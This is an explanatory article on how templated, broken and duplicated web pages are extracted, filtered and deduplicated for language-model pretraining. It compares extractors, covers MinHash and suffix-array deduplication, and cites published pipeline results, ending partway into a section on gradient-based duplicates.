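# How templated, broken and duplicated web pages in pretraining data shape language models

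## How does a web page become training text?

A language model is a program that predicts text. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learned from trillions of words, most of them from web pages. On the web, shops generate thousands of nearly identical product pages, news sites reprint the same agency story, and servers return an error message where an article should be. Developers therefore clean web text before they train on it, but they disagree about how much cleaning helps and what useful text it removes.

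Language models train on web pages mainly during pretraining, the first and longest training stage, in which they learn to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on the model's answers. Developing the base model takes most of the computing, more than 90% in the case of *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

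### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often 50,000 or more. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. It is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The training loss is the sum of these penalties over every token in the training text:

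L = − Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps that lower this sum.

Researchers usually quote the average loss per token. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), random guessing would give a loss of about 10.8, and a model with one billion parameters reached 3.37 on text held out of its training data. A model that gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 29 every time would get the same score.

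Because the loss is a sum, each stored copy of a passage adds its own terms. If passage *s* occurs *n* times and each copy contributes a loss of ℓ(*s*), together they contribute *n* × ℓ(*s*). So a passage stored 1,000 times initially has 1,000 times as much influence on the model as a passage stored once.

The influence of a repeated passage relative to a new one shrinks as training goes on. Each token pushes up the model's score for it in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. Early in training, *p* is close to zero, so each copy pushes with a strength of nearly 1. Once the model predicts every token of the passage with a probability of 0.99, each copy pushes with a strength of 0.01, so a thousand copies add up to 10, compared with at most 1 for a passage that is new to the model. By then the model can reproduce much of the repeated passage, but each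 further copy still takes as much computing as a new page of the same length.

### From crawl to dataset

Most open pretraining datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Paris (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, lists nine such datasets and says that the web data used to train the GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM models also comes from Common Crawl. The datasets are then processed in similar ways. *FLUX* (2026), which presents its own pipeline, describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely homogeneous.

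An invented page from a small shop that sells a kettle shows what the steps do. The page has a menu ("Home, Kettles, Toasters, Basket"), a cookie notice ("We use cookies to improve your visit"), a copyright line, and one sentence of real content: "This kettle switches itself off when the water reaches 80Â°C, which suits green tea." The stray "Â" is an encoding error that appeared because a program read the degree sign with the wrong character table.

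First, a crawler visits the page and stores its HTML, the code a browser uses to build what a visitor sees. The Common Crawl archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Paris points out that no later filter can recover pages the crawler never fetches.

An extractor then turns the HTML into plain text. *CCNet* (2019), an early pipeline, used the text files that Common Crawl supplies alongside the raw pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead ran a stricter extractor on the raw HTML to build its dataset, DCLM. Web pages contain far more code than text. In the crawl described in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the compressed raw files take up 84.78 tebibytes and the text files 5.84. A loose extractor would keep the shop's menu, cookie notice and copyright line, while a strict one might leave only the sentence about the kettle, though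 both would keep the "Â".

Language identification is usually quick. A small classifier labels the kettle page as English, and an English-only dataset keeps it.

Heuristic filters, which apply fixed rules such as a word blocklist or a limit on repeated lines, are more likely to reject the kettle page. One rule in the DCLM pipeline, as Mohri and colleagues describe it, requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". The kettle sentence contains only one, "the", so the strictly extracted page fails. If the cookie notice is left in, its "to" brings the count to two and the page passes. A better extractor can therefore lead to a worse result at the next step. Length rules would probably remove the page either way. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's account of an open model with 70 billion parameters, the shortest web documents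 in the finished dataset have 40 words, which is more than the kettle page has even with its menu.

If the shop had written a longer description and the page had got through, the next step would be deduplication, which finds copies and removes all but one or limits their number. The crawler has probably visited the same address in several months, and exact matching removes the repeats if the text has not changed. The shop also sells the kettle in red and in blue, on pages that differ by one word, and only a search for near-duplicates finds those. *Olmo 3* adds a pass that cuts repeated passages out of otherwise distinct documents. It looks for runs of 500 bytes or more, so a one-line cookie notice would stay in.

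The last large cut comes from a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by how much they resemble a chosen set of good examples. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages by score. Their good examples were instruction-style texts and highly upvoted posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A product page would probably score low.

Developers mix the remaining pages with code, academic papers and encyclopedias. *Olmo 3* sorts web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, drops low-scoring pages and repeats the best ones up to seven times. General web pages make up 76% of its final six-trillion-token mix. If the kettle page is still included, the model is trained to predict its "Â" like any other token. The steps above don't repair the character, although some pipelines fix encoding errors separately.

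Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, more selective mix of data. In *Olmo 3*, this stage uses 100 billion tokens, fewer than a third of which come from web pages. Developers then post-train the model, mostly on material they have written, generated or selected for the purpose.

The order of the cleaning steps varies. *CCNet* removes repeated paragraphs before it identifies the language. *K2-V2* identifies the language straight after extraction and runs global deduplication last. *Olmo 3* runs most of its heuristic filters first, then identifies the language, deduplicates, and finally applies the classifier. The order affects duplicate counts as well as speed, because pages removed by earlier steps are not counted.

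### Templated, broken and duplicated pages

A templated page is made by filling slots in a fixed pattern, so that thousands of pages differ in only a few words. Product listings are a common example. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten large datasets and also found templated pages from a reverse phone lookup site, with one page per phone number, and near-identical help pages from forums that run the same software, phpBB. They found some of these by plotting document lengths. The curve should be smooth in a natural collection, so a spike at one exact length suggests that a machine produced the documents of that length.

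A page is broken if its stored text is damaged or lacks content. Some broken pages contain encoding errors, like the kettle's "Â". Others contain only a notice asking the visitor to enable JavaScript, which is all a crawler receives from some sites that build their pages in the browser. The most frequent document in OSCAR, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl, is a forum notice that appears 1.8 million times and begins "In order to login you must be registered". Elazar and colleagues also report that many duplicates look like automatic replies from websites that were blocking the crawler. A small number of documents, including 3,877 in the RedPajama dataset, have no text at all.

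A duplicated page repeats text that the dataset already holds, though the text itself may be perfectly good. A syndicated news story appears on hundreds of newspaper sites, and a crawler collects a popular article again on every visit. *K2-V2* reports that small groups of duplicates tend to be successive versions of one document, such as a staff list that someone edits over the years, while groups of 1,000 or more usually consist of standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions.

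These faults overlap, as the login notice shows, but fixing one can leave another in place. C4, a widely used dataset, still contained the phone lookup pages after all exact duplicates had been removed, because every page had a different number on it. Deduplicating the login notices would still leave one useless page. A filter for damaged or low-grade text would not remove the five-hundredth copy of a well-written news story. Encoding errors need repair or a better extractor, pages without content need rules that recognize them, templated pages need a search for near-matches or repeated passages, and copies need deduplication.

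### How much of a crawl do the filters remove?

Li and colleagues built the raw pool for DCLM from all of Common Crawl from before 2023, about 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. Their filtered dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. Mohri and colleagues ran the same filters on a random sample and kept 2.1%. When they ran some of the filters separately, the English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens, a limit on repetition within a document kept 45.3%, and the rule about common words kept 50.4%. All the heuristic rules together kept 13%.

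The 98% that filtering removes is not all junk. Much of what the English filter removes is ordinary writing in other languages, and a classifier set to keep the top tenth discards the other nine tenths however good the pages are. The pool also reflects an older web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022.

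*Olmo 3* gives the fullest count of what each step removes, starting from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl up to the end of 2024.

| Step | Web documents left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion | |
| Heuristic and language filters | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text |

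Two thirds of the documents that had passed every earlier filter were extra exact copies. Repeat visits to the same addresses explain much of this. Common Crawl reports that only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl came from addresses it had never visited before. *Dolma* (2024), an earlier dataset from the Allen Institute, removed 53% of its web pages by keeping one copy per address. Older crawls lose more pages this way. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) kept only the newest version of each page, and fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained.

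Deduplicated datasets can still hold many copies, depending on how much of the data was compared. FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, was deduplicated within each crawl but not across crawls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 79 million English articles by state-controlled media in FineWeb. Keeping one version per web address left 21 million.

Published duplicate rates do not all measure the same thing. Elazar and colleagues report that about half of the documents in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, are duplicates. They count every document that has an identical twin, including the copy that deduplication would keep. In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion documents form 342 million groups of identical documents, so keeping one document from each group would remove about 39% of the collection. Their figure for another dataset, The Pile, is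 above 60%, but its makers repeated some sources on purpose.

*K2-V2* found that only about 17% of its 48.8 billion filtered documents were exact duplicates, compared with 67% in *Olmo 3*, although both drew on around a hundred snapshots of the same archive. *K2-V2* describes its removal of exact duplicates as local, so copies in different parts of the collection probably remained until the later search for near-duplicates removed them. The web portion of the finished dataset has 6.4 billion documents, fewer than *Olmo 3* kept.

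The lowest figure comes from the archive itself, Common Crawl, which compares its monthly crawls by content and finds an overlap close to the method's 1% error. That comparison covers two crawls at a time, whereas *Olmo 3* pooled 104. It also relies on a digital fingerprint of each page's raw HTML, so a new advertisement or timestamp changes the fingerprint even when an extractor would produce exactly the same text.

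## What is lost when menus and other boilerplate are stripped?

Extractors try to remove boilerplate, meaning the menus, cookie notices and footers that come from a site's template. They also discard tables, computer code and sometimes whole pages of useful prose. The loss barely affects scores on standard benchmarks, the sets of test questions researchers use to compare models. So most developers of open datasets have picked one extractor, run it on every page and focused on filtering the result.

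### How extractors decide what counts as content

The simplest approach is to keep everything. Common Crawl supplies plain-text files that hold the body text of each page without its HTML code. In HTML, the "body" is the whole displayed page, so menus and footers stay in. C4 and RedPajama started from these files. *CCNet* did too, but it deletes repeated paragraphs, and Perone (2023) points out that this also removes a lot of menus, cookie warnings and contact details. These look like duplicates because a site repeats them on every page.

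Resiliparse, which DCLM's developers chose for its speed, identifies boilerplate by the labels in a page's HTML. Web designers often put a menu in a tag called "nav" and a footer in one called "footer", and Resiliparse removes the contents of both. *HTML2Text*, a page of the Resiliparse manual, shows the effect on a small example page. Plain conversion gives two menu entries, a heading, two lines of text, an image description and a copyright line. With boilerplate removal switched on, the menu entries and the copyright line disappear. The rules run quickly, but they can miss a menu that has no recognizable label.

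JusText looks mainly at the text itself. It cuts the page into blocks wherever the HTML starts a new paragraph, heading, list item or table cell. For each block it measures the length, the link density (the share of the text that belongs to links) and the share of stopwords, which are common function words such as "the", "of" and "which". Menus consist of links and contain few stopwords, and ordinary sentences are the reverse. With the default settings listed in NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, the documentation of a data-cleaning toolkit, the rules work like this:

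- If links make up more than 20% of a block, jusText discards it.
- If a block has fewer than 70 characters, jusText discards it when it contains a link and otherwise postpones the decision.
- Among longer blocks, jusText discards those with less than 30% stopwords. It accepts those with more than 200 characters and at least 32% stopwords, and postpones the rest.
- Postponed blocks follow their neighbours, because content and boilerplate both tend to come in clusters.

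The kettle page's one real sentence has 84 characters, and about 40% of its words are stopwords, so jusText would neither accept nor reject it outright. It would instead classify the sentence by the neighbouring blocks, which are a menu, a cookie notice and a copyright line. Because the page has no accepted block, jusText would discard the sentence too.

Trafilatura (Barbaresi, 2021) combines both approaches. The program first deletes parts of the page with labels such as "nav". It then looks for containers with names like "entry-content", which common publishing software gives to the article, and checks the length and link density of what it finds. If the result looks faulty, it can run two other extractors, one of them jusText, and compare the outputs, mostly by length. If nothing has worked, it looks for stray text. Trafilatura can also record the author, date and site name as separate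 metadata, so a dataset that keeps only the main text may lose these clues to how reliable a page is.

FineWeb and RefinedWeb (the dataset behind the Falcon models) both extract text with trafilatura. Nemotron-CC, a dataset from NVIDIA, uses jusText instead because it left more tokens after quality filtering.

### Three extractors on the same pages

*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of extractor matters. The team ran resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText separately on the same raw HTML, applied DCLM's filters and deduplication to each version, and compared which pages remained.

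Only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one extractor. The filters run on the extracted text, not the original page, so a small difference in what an extractor keeps can decide whether a page gets through, as the cookie notice did for the kettle page. The 39% figure understates the overlap, because deduplication may keep one of two near-duplicates in the resiliparse version and the other in the trafilatura version, and the comparison then counts them as different pages. But some of the differences are systematic. On 27% of the web domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor supplied at least 60% of the pages.

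As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose running all three extractors and pooling the results, keeping one version of any page that passes filtering in more than one. In their largest experiment, resiliparse alone left 386 billion tokens after filtering, and the pool had 565 billion, or 46% more. They reached the paper's headline gain of up to 71% by also relaxing the quality classifier's cutoff for the trafilatura and jusText versions, from the top 11% of pages to the top 15%. A second round of near-duplicate removal reduced the gain to 58%.

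Models with seven billion parameters did about equally well on average whether they were trained on the original or the enlarged data. Across DCLM's 22 general tests, they averaged 47.4 with resiliparse alone and 47.6 with the 71% larger pool. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the score fell from 52.9 to 50.8 with the larger pool. Loosening the filter on resiliparse's output until it gave a similar number of tokens led to lower scores on both, with 47.1 on the general tests and 47.4 on MMLU. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

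The larger pool was unlikely to have raised the scores in that experiment, because each model trained on 276 billion tokens and resiliparse alone had supplied more than that. Extra pages should help once a developer runs out of new text. To simulate that shortage, the team took a quarter of a smaller raw collection and trained one-billion-parameter models on it for much longer. The resiliparse data repeated 15 times, and its model scored 30.8. The largest pool repeated fewer than nine times, and its model scored 33.5. With the full collection, where even the resiliparse data repeated fewer than four times, the gap shrank to about half a point or less.

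### Damage to tables and code

The extractors differ much more on pages with tables. Li and colleagues selected pages with data tables from the raw HTML, before extraction. A table needed a header, at least ten rows and three columns, and the same number of columns in every row. A small classifier then removed useless tables, such as clothing size charts and empty calendars. The team extracted the remaining pages in three ways, mixed each version with four times as much general web text, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each mixture.

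On WikiTableQuestions, which asks questions about the contents of tables, the model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9, the trafilatura model 3.7 and the jusText model 1.6. A model trained on twice as many tokens, but without any of the selected table pages, scored 1.1. The table pages were therefore almost useless for this task once jusText had processed them.

JusText usually deletes tables altogether, as expected from its rules, since a cell that holds a number contains no stopwords. The other two extractors keep tables but can break them. Resiliparse separates cells with spaces and sometimes runs columns together. Trafilatura marks rows and columns with vertical bars but can lose the cells' contents. One page in the study, from a Pokémon encyclopedia, lists the moves of a creature called Whiscash, including one with a power of 80 and an accuracy of 90%. Resiliparse wrote these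 values as "08080 09090%", probably because the page's code contains hidden sorting numbers next to the visible ones. Trafilatura kept the column headings but lost most of the rows. The page was intact when the crawler stored it, so the extractors introduced both errors.

Resiliparse still did better when the team varied the share of table pages from 10% to 50% and when they put the test tables in other formats, including trafilatura's. They could not tell whether layout, missing cells or the surrounding text explained the difference.

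For computer code, the team continued training an existing DCLM model on 200 billion tokens. A quarter of these were ordinary source code, and another quarter were web pages containing code, such as tutorials and forum answers. The team then used HumanEval to test how well the models completed short functions in five programming languages. The average score was 25.0 when the code pages were extracted with resiliparse, 24.0 with trafilatura and 21.4 with jusText. Replacing the code pages with general web text gave 22.5, so jusText's version was worse than no code pages. When the team trained models from scratch, leaving out the code pages gave the best average, 18.9, and jusText again gave the worst, 16.1.

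JusText often drops code blocks. Trafilatura keeps some of them but collapses line breaks and removes indentation, which is part of a program's meaning in Python. Li and colleagues suggest that better spacing may explain resiliparse's small lead over trafilatura. But trafilatura's version scored higher in their Python results, with 28.0 against 26.7 in the continued training and 23.2 against 20.5 from scratch. The ordinary source code in the mixture may have taught the models the correct layout anyway.

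The table below compares the three extractors, all tested with seven-billion-parameter models. The first two rows come from the same experiment, the third from the experiment on tables, and the last from the continued training on code.

| | Resiliparse | Trafilatura | jusText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens left after filtering | 193 billion | 135 billion | 124 billion |
| Average of 22 general tests | 42.6 | 41.9 | 41.2 |
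| WikiTableQuestions | 11.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval, average of five languages | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.4 |

Differences as small as those in the second row may be due to chance. When the team trained three one-billion-parameter models on trafilatura's text, changing only the random starting conditions, the scores ranged from 27.7 to 29.6.

The general average is also a poor measure of how well a model handles tables, because the tests behind it hardly involve them. The original DCLM model and Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, have general averages of 56.0 and 56.5, but they scored 5.0 and 29.3 on WikiTableQuestions. The team raised DCLM's score to 22.7 by repeating only the last stage of its training with resiliparse's table pages mixed in. The general average fell by about two points, but blending the new model's parameters with the old ones recovered most of that loss.

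### Language models as extractors

A language model can also extract the main content. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describe closely related versions of one such tool, built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. A program simplifies the page's HTML and cuts it into blocks, and a small model with 0.6 billion parameters labels each block "main" or "other". The program then copies the "main" blocks from a fuller version of the HTML. Because the model can output only labels, it cannot add invented text.

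A larger language model labelled the training examples, 986,442 pages for Dripper and 870,945 for the AICC version. Dripper processes about three pages per second on one A100 GPU. At that rate, it would need about 22 years for Common Crawl's October 2026 archive alone. To reduce the work, Ma and colleagues group pages of the same site that share a layout, run the model on one page per group, and turn its decisions into simple rules for the rest. By their count, 300 billion pages fall into about 1.2 billion groups, so the model has to process only 0.4% of them.

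To measure accuracy, the laboratory had people mark the main content of more than 7,800 pages. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many five-word sequences an extractor's output shares with the marked text. Liu and colleagues report 0.878 for Dripper, 0.640 for trafilatura, 0.629 for resiliparse and 0.478 for jusText. But the same people built the tool and the benchmark and decided what counts as content. Their rules include user comments, for example, and exclude usernames and timestamps. Dripper's lead over trafilatura is smaller on an older benchmark that combines datasets from other groups, where Dripper scores 0.816 and trafilatura 0.783.

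The laboratory also trained language models on text extracted from two Common Crawl snapshots, once with its own tool and once with trafilatura. It applied the same filters and deduplication to both versions and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 62 billion tokens of each. Average accuracy across 13 benchmarks was 50.82% with its own tool and 49.74% with trafilatura. The AICC and Dripper papers report the same figures to the second decimal, so they count as one experiment.

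A gain of about one point is small next to the run-to-run variation that Li and colleagues found, although they used different tests. The new tool's model was ahead at 14 of 15 checkpoints, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all 15 come from the same pair of training runs. Even if the gain is real, cleaner text may not be the cause. The new tool's documents were 16% longer on average, so the model may have benefited from content that trafilatura removed.

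An extractor that copies a page faithfully doesn't always produce the best training text. Ma and colleagues scored how well extractors preserve the structure of tables, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own tool got 0.74, trafilatura 0.34 and resiliparse 0.02. Yet in Li and colleagues' training experiment, resiliparse's tables were by far the most useful. Resiliparse probably scores low even on tables where it keeps every cell, because it writes them as plain spaced text. A model can apparently still learn from such text.

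### Does boilerplate do harm if it stays in?

A direct test would train two models on the same pages, one with the menus and footers left in and one without, and change nothing else. The experiments on resiliparse, trafilatura, jusText and Dripper instead compare one way of removing boilerplate with another.

According to Ma and colleagues, DCLM found that text extracted with resiliparse and with trafilatura both gave clearly better models than Common Crawl's plain-text files, which keep the boilerplate. This supports removing boilerplate, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because changing the extractor also changes which pages pass the filters, and some of the improvement may come from that.

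The loss formula suggests that keeping boilerplate mainly wastes computation, because a model soon learns little from more copies of a footer that appears on thousands of pages. This is an inference, and it doesn't rule out other effects, such as template phrases appearing in the model's output.

*Web2Text* (Vogels, Ganea and Eickhoff, 2018) tested how removing boilerplate affects a search engine. It indexed 733 million web pages as raw content, then again after cleaning them with each of several extractors, including its own. With one standard ranking method, 31.6% of the top ten results were relevant for the raw pages. *Web2Text*'s extractor raised this to 36.1%, but four cruder ones lowered it to between 27.9% and 30.4%. The worst of the four had recovered only 36% of the main content in a separate test, so losing main content harmed search results more than leaving the menus in.

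## What counts as a duplicate, and how are duplicates found?

An extractor processes one page at a time, so it cannot detect that a shop has put the same returns policy on 300 product pages, or that the crawler stored one of those pages in 40 different months. Finding copies requires comparing pages with each other, but a billion pages form about 500 quadrillion pairs, too many to check one by one. Practical methods therefore use shortcuts to group likely copies. The strictest methods count pages as copies only if every character matches, while the loosest also count translations.

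### Identical documents

The strictest method compares whole documents by their hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, but changing a single character produces an unrelated one. The program keeps one page for each code. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) hashed the English pages from twelve years of Common Crawl, which cut them from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion, or by 78%. The same step removed 67% of pages in *Olmo 3*, which ran its heuristic filters first.

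Storing billions of codes takes a lot of memory. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, and *K2-V2* instead use a Bloom filter, a fixed-size table of bits. The program switches on a few bits for each document, at positions determined by the document's hash. If the next document's bits are all on already, the program discards it as a duplicate. A Bloom filter never misses an exact copy, but it occasionally discards a unique document because earlier documents switched on all of its bits.

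### Repeated passages

Whole-document hashing misses a paragraph that appears on thousands of otherwise different pages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, search for any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. They join all the documents into one sequence and build a suffix array, which lists every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

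Their example is the word "banana". The pieces that run from each letter to the end of the word are, in alphabetical order, "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". They start at letters 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, and those numbers are the suffix array. Sorting puts repeated text side by side, so the program finds every repeat by comparing each entry with the next one. For example, the neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs at letters 4 and 2.

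Very short repeats are normal in any language, so a duplicate needs a minimum length. Lee and colleagues checked matches of 25 tokens by hand, found no false ones, and set the minimum at 50 to be safe. C4's developers had already removed many repeats, but 7.2% of its tokens were still in repeated passages of at least that length. One 61-word sentence of wedding advice occurred 61,036 times.

The suffix array for C4's 350 gigabytes of text takes up 1.5 terabytes, so developers of larger datasets split the work. *Olmo 3* divided 9.8 billion documents into 56 parts and searched each part separately, so it never compared copies in different parts.

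### Near-duplicates

Lee and colleagues also found many pages in C4 that differ by only a few words, such as a record shop's sold-out notices and a parking service's pages for individual restaurants. The usual way to find such pages is MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes its use for FineWeb.

The program first cuts each page into 5-grams, which are overlapping runs of five words. The kettle sentence begins with "This kettle switches itself off", followed by "kettle switches itself off when". The Jaccard similarity *s* of two pages is the number of different 5-grams that both contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

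s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

MinHash estimates this without comparing the full texts. A hash function gives every 5-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps the lowest number from each page. Each 5-gram on the two pages is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The two kept numbers match if both pages contain that 5-gram and differ otherwise, so they match with probability *s*.

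FineWeb uses 112 hash functions and divides the resulting 112 numbers into 14 bands of 8. Two pages match if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one band. The program only has to group pages with identical bands, which is much faster than checking pairs. For *b* bands with *r* hashes each, the chance of a match follows in four steps:

- The pages agree on every number in a given band with probability s^r.
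- They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
- They differ somewhere in every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- They match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

At a similarity of 0.75, for example, 0.75^8 is about 0.10. Each of FineWeb's bands therefore fails to match with probability 0.90, and all 14 fail with probability 0.90^14, or about 0.23. That leaves a 77% chance of catching the pair. Lee and colleagues use a much larger signature of 9,000 hashes, in 450 bands of 20. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a dataset of Somali web pages, uses only 64, in 16 bands of 4. The formula gives these chances of a match:

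| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 | 16 bands of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% | 99.98% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

More hashes give a sharper cutoff, but Lee and colleagues' setting needs 80 times as many as FineWeb's. Penedo and colleagues accepted more uncertainty around FineWeb's threshold to save computing and storage.

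A remedy that takes less computation is to match loosely and then check the results. *SomaliWeb v1* computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each matched pair and counts the pair as duplicates only if it is at least 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Such checks remove false matches but cannot recover pairs that the bands missed. Thresholds are also hard to compare across datasets. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses FineWeb's 14 bands of 8 hashes on runs of five characters instead of five words, so a similarity of 0.8 there is not equivalent to 0.8 in FineWeb.

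If page A matches page B and page B matches page C, FineWeb groups all three and keeps one at random, even if A and C would not match directly. Most groups that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 pages.

The amount of text left after deduplication depends heavily on which pages the program compares. With the same MinHash settings, Penedo and colleagues kept 20 trillion tokens when they deduplicated each crawl separately and 4 trillion when they compared pages across all 96 crawls.

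### Two product pages with the same template

Suppose the kettle shop writes 20 words about each product and adds the same 200 words about delivery, returns and guarantees. The kettle page and the toaster page then contain 216 5-grams each, of which 196 come entirely from the shared text. Together the pages have 236 different 5-grams, so their similarity is 196/236, or 0.83. With FineWeb's settings, there is a 97% chance that the two pages would match, and deduplication would then remove one of them, along with the only description of that product. If the extractor had already removed the 200 shared words, this step would have kept both pages.

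Suppose the shop also publishes two 2,000-word buying guides, each with the same 200 words as a footer. The guides share 196 of their 3,796 distinct 5-grams, a similarity of 0.05. The chance of a match is less than one in a billion, so the footer stays in both guides and in every other long page on the site.

MinHash can miss templated pages even when they contain little besides the template, because changing one word alters up to five 5-grams. If every tenth word differs, two pages share 90% of their words but only half of their 5-grams. Their similarity is then one third, and the chance of a match is 0.2%. While building CuraWeb, Li and colleagues found families of such pages that MinHash had missed, including tax and salary calculators with one page per state. The largest families had hundreds of thousands of pages.

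Jaccard similarity is also low when a short document sits inside a much longer one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish writing from before 1918, reports a separate test for this. After MinHash had run, 180 of 2,944 evaluation documents still had at least half their content in the training documents.

### How many copies of a passage should stay?

In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent examine repeated passages that MinHash does not remove. They split a deduplicated dataset into lines and counted how often each one occurred. Lines that occurred once made up 54% of the text, those that occurred two to four times 22%, and those that occurred more than 20 times 11%. The most frequent repeats were mostly menus, licences, advertisements and automatic messages.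 Rarer ones included ordinary paragraphs and quotations that might be worth keeping. Long repeats tended to be templates or copied passages, while short ones were often titles and common phrases.

Searching separate parts of a dataset with suffix arrays can remove most copies of frequent passages while keeping most copies of rare ones. If a passage has *C* copies scattered at random over *N* parts, and the program deletes every copy that shares a part with another, each copy survives with probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1), which falls as *C* grows. Wang and colleagues consider this useful, but the developer can control it only by changing the number of parts.

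Their method keeps the pattern but counts copies across the whole dataset. It cuts documents at line and sentence breaks, merges pieces shorter than 32 characters with the text that follows, and hashes each piece. Outside computer code, it first replaces numbers with a placeholder, so that two template sentences with different prices match. It then decides how many copies to keep from the count *C* and the length *L* in characters:

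g(C) = C × 0.97^(C−1)

copies kept = 1 + (g(C) − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up

The program keeps one copy of any piece of 512 characters or more. For a 64-character line, it keeps seven copies if the line occurs 10 times, five if it occurs 100 times and one if it occurs 1,000 times. To avoid leaving small gaps in the text, it deletes only continuous stretches of at least 100 characters, so more copies can remain than the formula allows.

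The method would keep one copy of each sentence in the kettle shop's policy, which is repeated on 300 pages, and mark the other copies for removal. Without MinHash, it would also leave the individual product descriptions in place. When Wang and colleagues used it after MinHash on FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, the resulting model averaged 52.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.1 for keeping one copy of everything and 52.8 for suffix arrays.

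Other developers record the repetition. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) keeps one page per group of near-duplicates but stores the size of the group, so that training can use some pages more often. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) gives pages from larger groups more weight but limits the weight of very large groups, which are probably spam or boilerplate. *Institutional Books* (2026) generally marks near-duplicate paragraphs and lets users of the dataset decide whether to delete them.

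### Different words, same meaning

A news story and its French translation have almost no 5-grams in common. Developers find such semantic duplicates using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings are is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

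*ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a small model for manufacturing text, uses SemDeDup to find duplicates. It embeds every page, groups the embeddings into 1,000 clusters, and removes pages that lie within a set distance of another page in their cluster. Comparing pages only within clusters keeps the number of comparisons manageable, but two similar pages in different clusters will both remain.

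Two pages can have a high similarity score and still say different things. Li and colleagues report that 37.5% of matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 were false, as judged by GPT-4o. Technical pages are especially prone to false matches because they share a lot of vocabulary. The CuraWeb pipeline therefore requires more than one close match before it removes a page. The threshold for removal is 10 points, and a neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.99 adds only 8. This reduced the share of false matches in the top range to 28%.

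Whether templated pages count as duplicates is debatable. Li and colleagues treat tax calculators for different places as equivalent, but a reader would want the tax rates, which differ from place to place.

### Do stronger models treat translations as repeats?

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that what counts as a duplicate also depends on the model. They compared documents' gradients, which describe how training on each document would change the model's parameters. If two documents' gradients point in the same direction, training on the second largely repeats the effect of training on the first.

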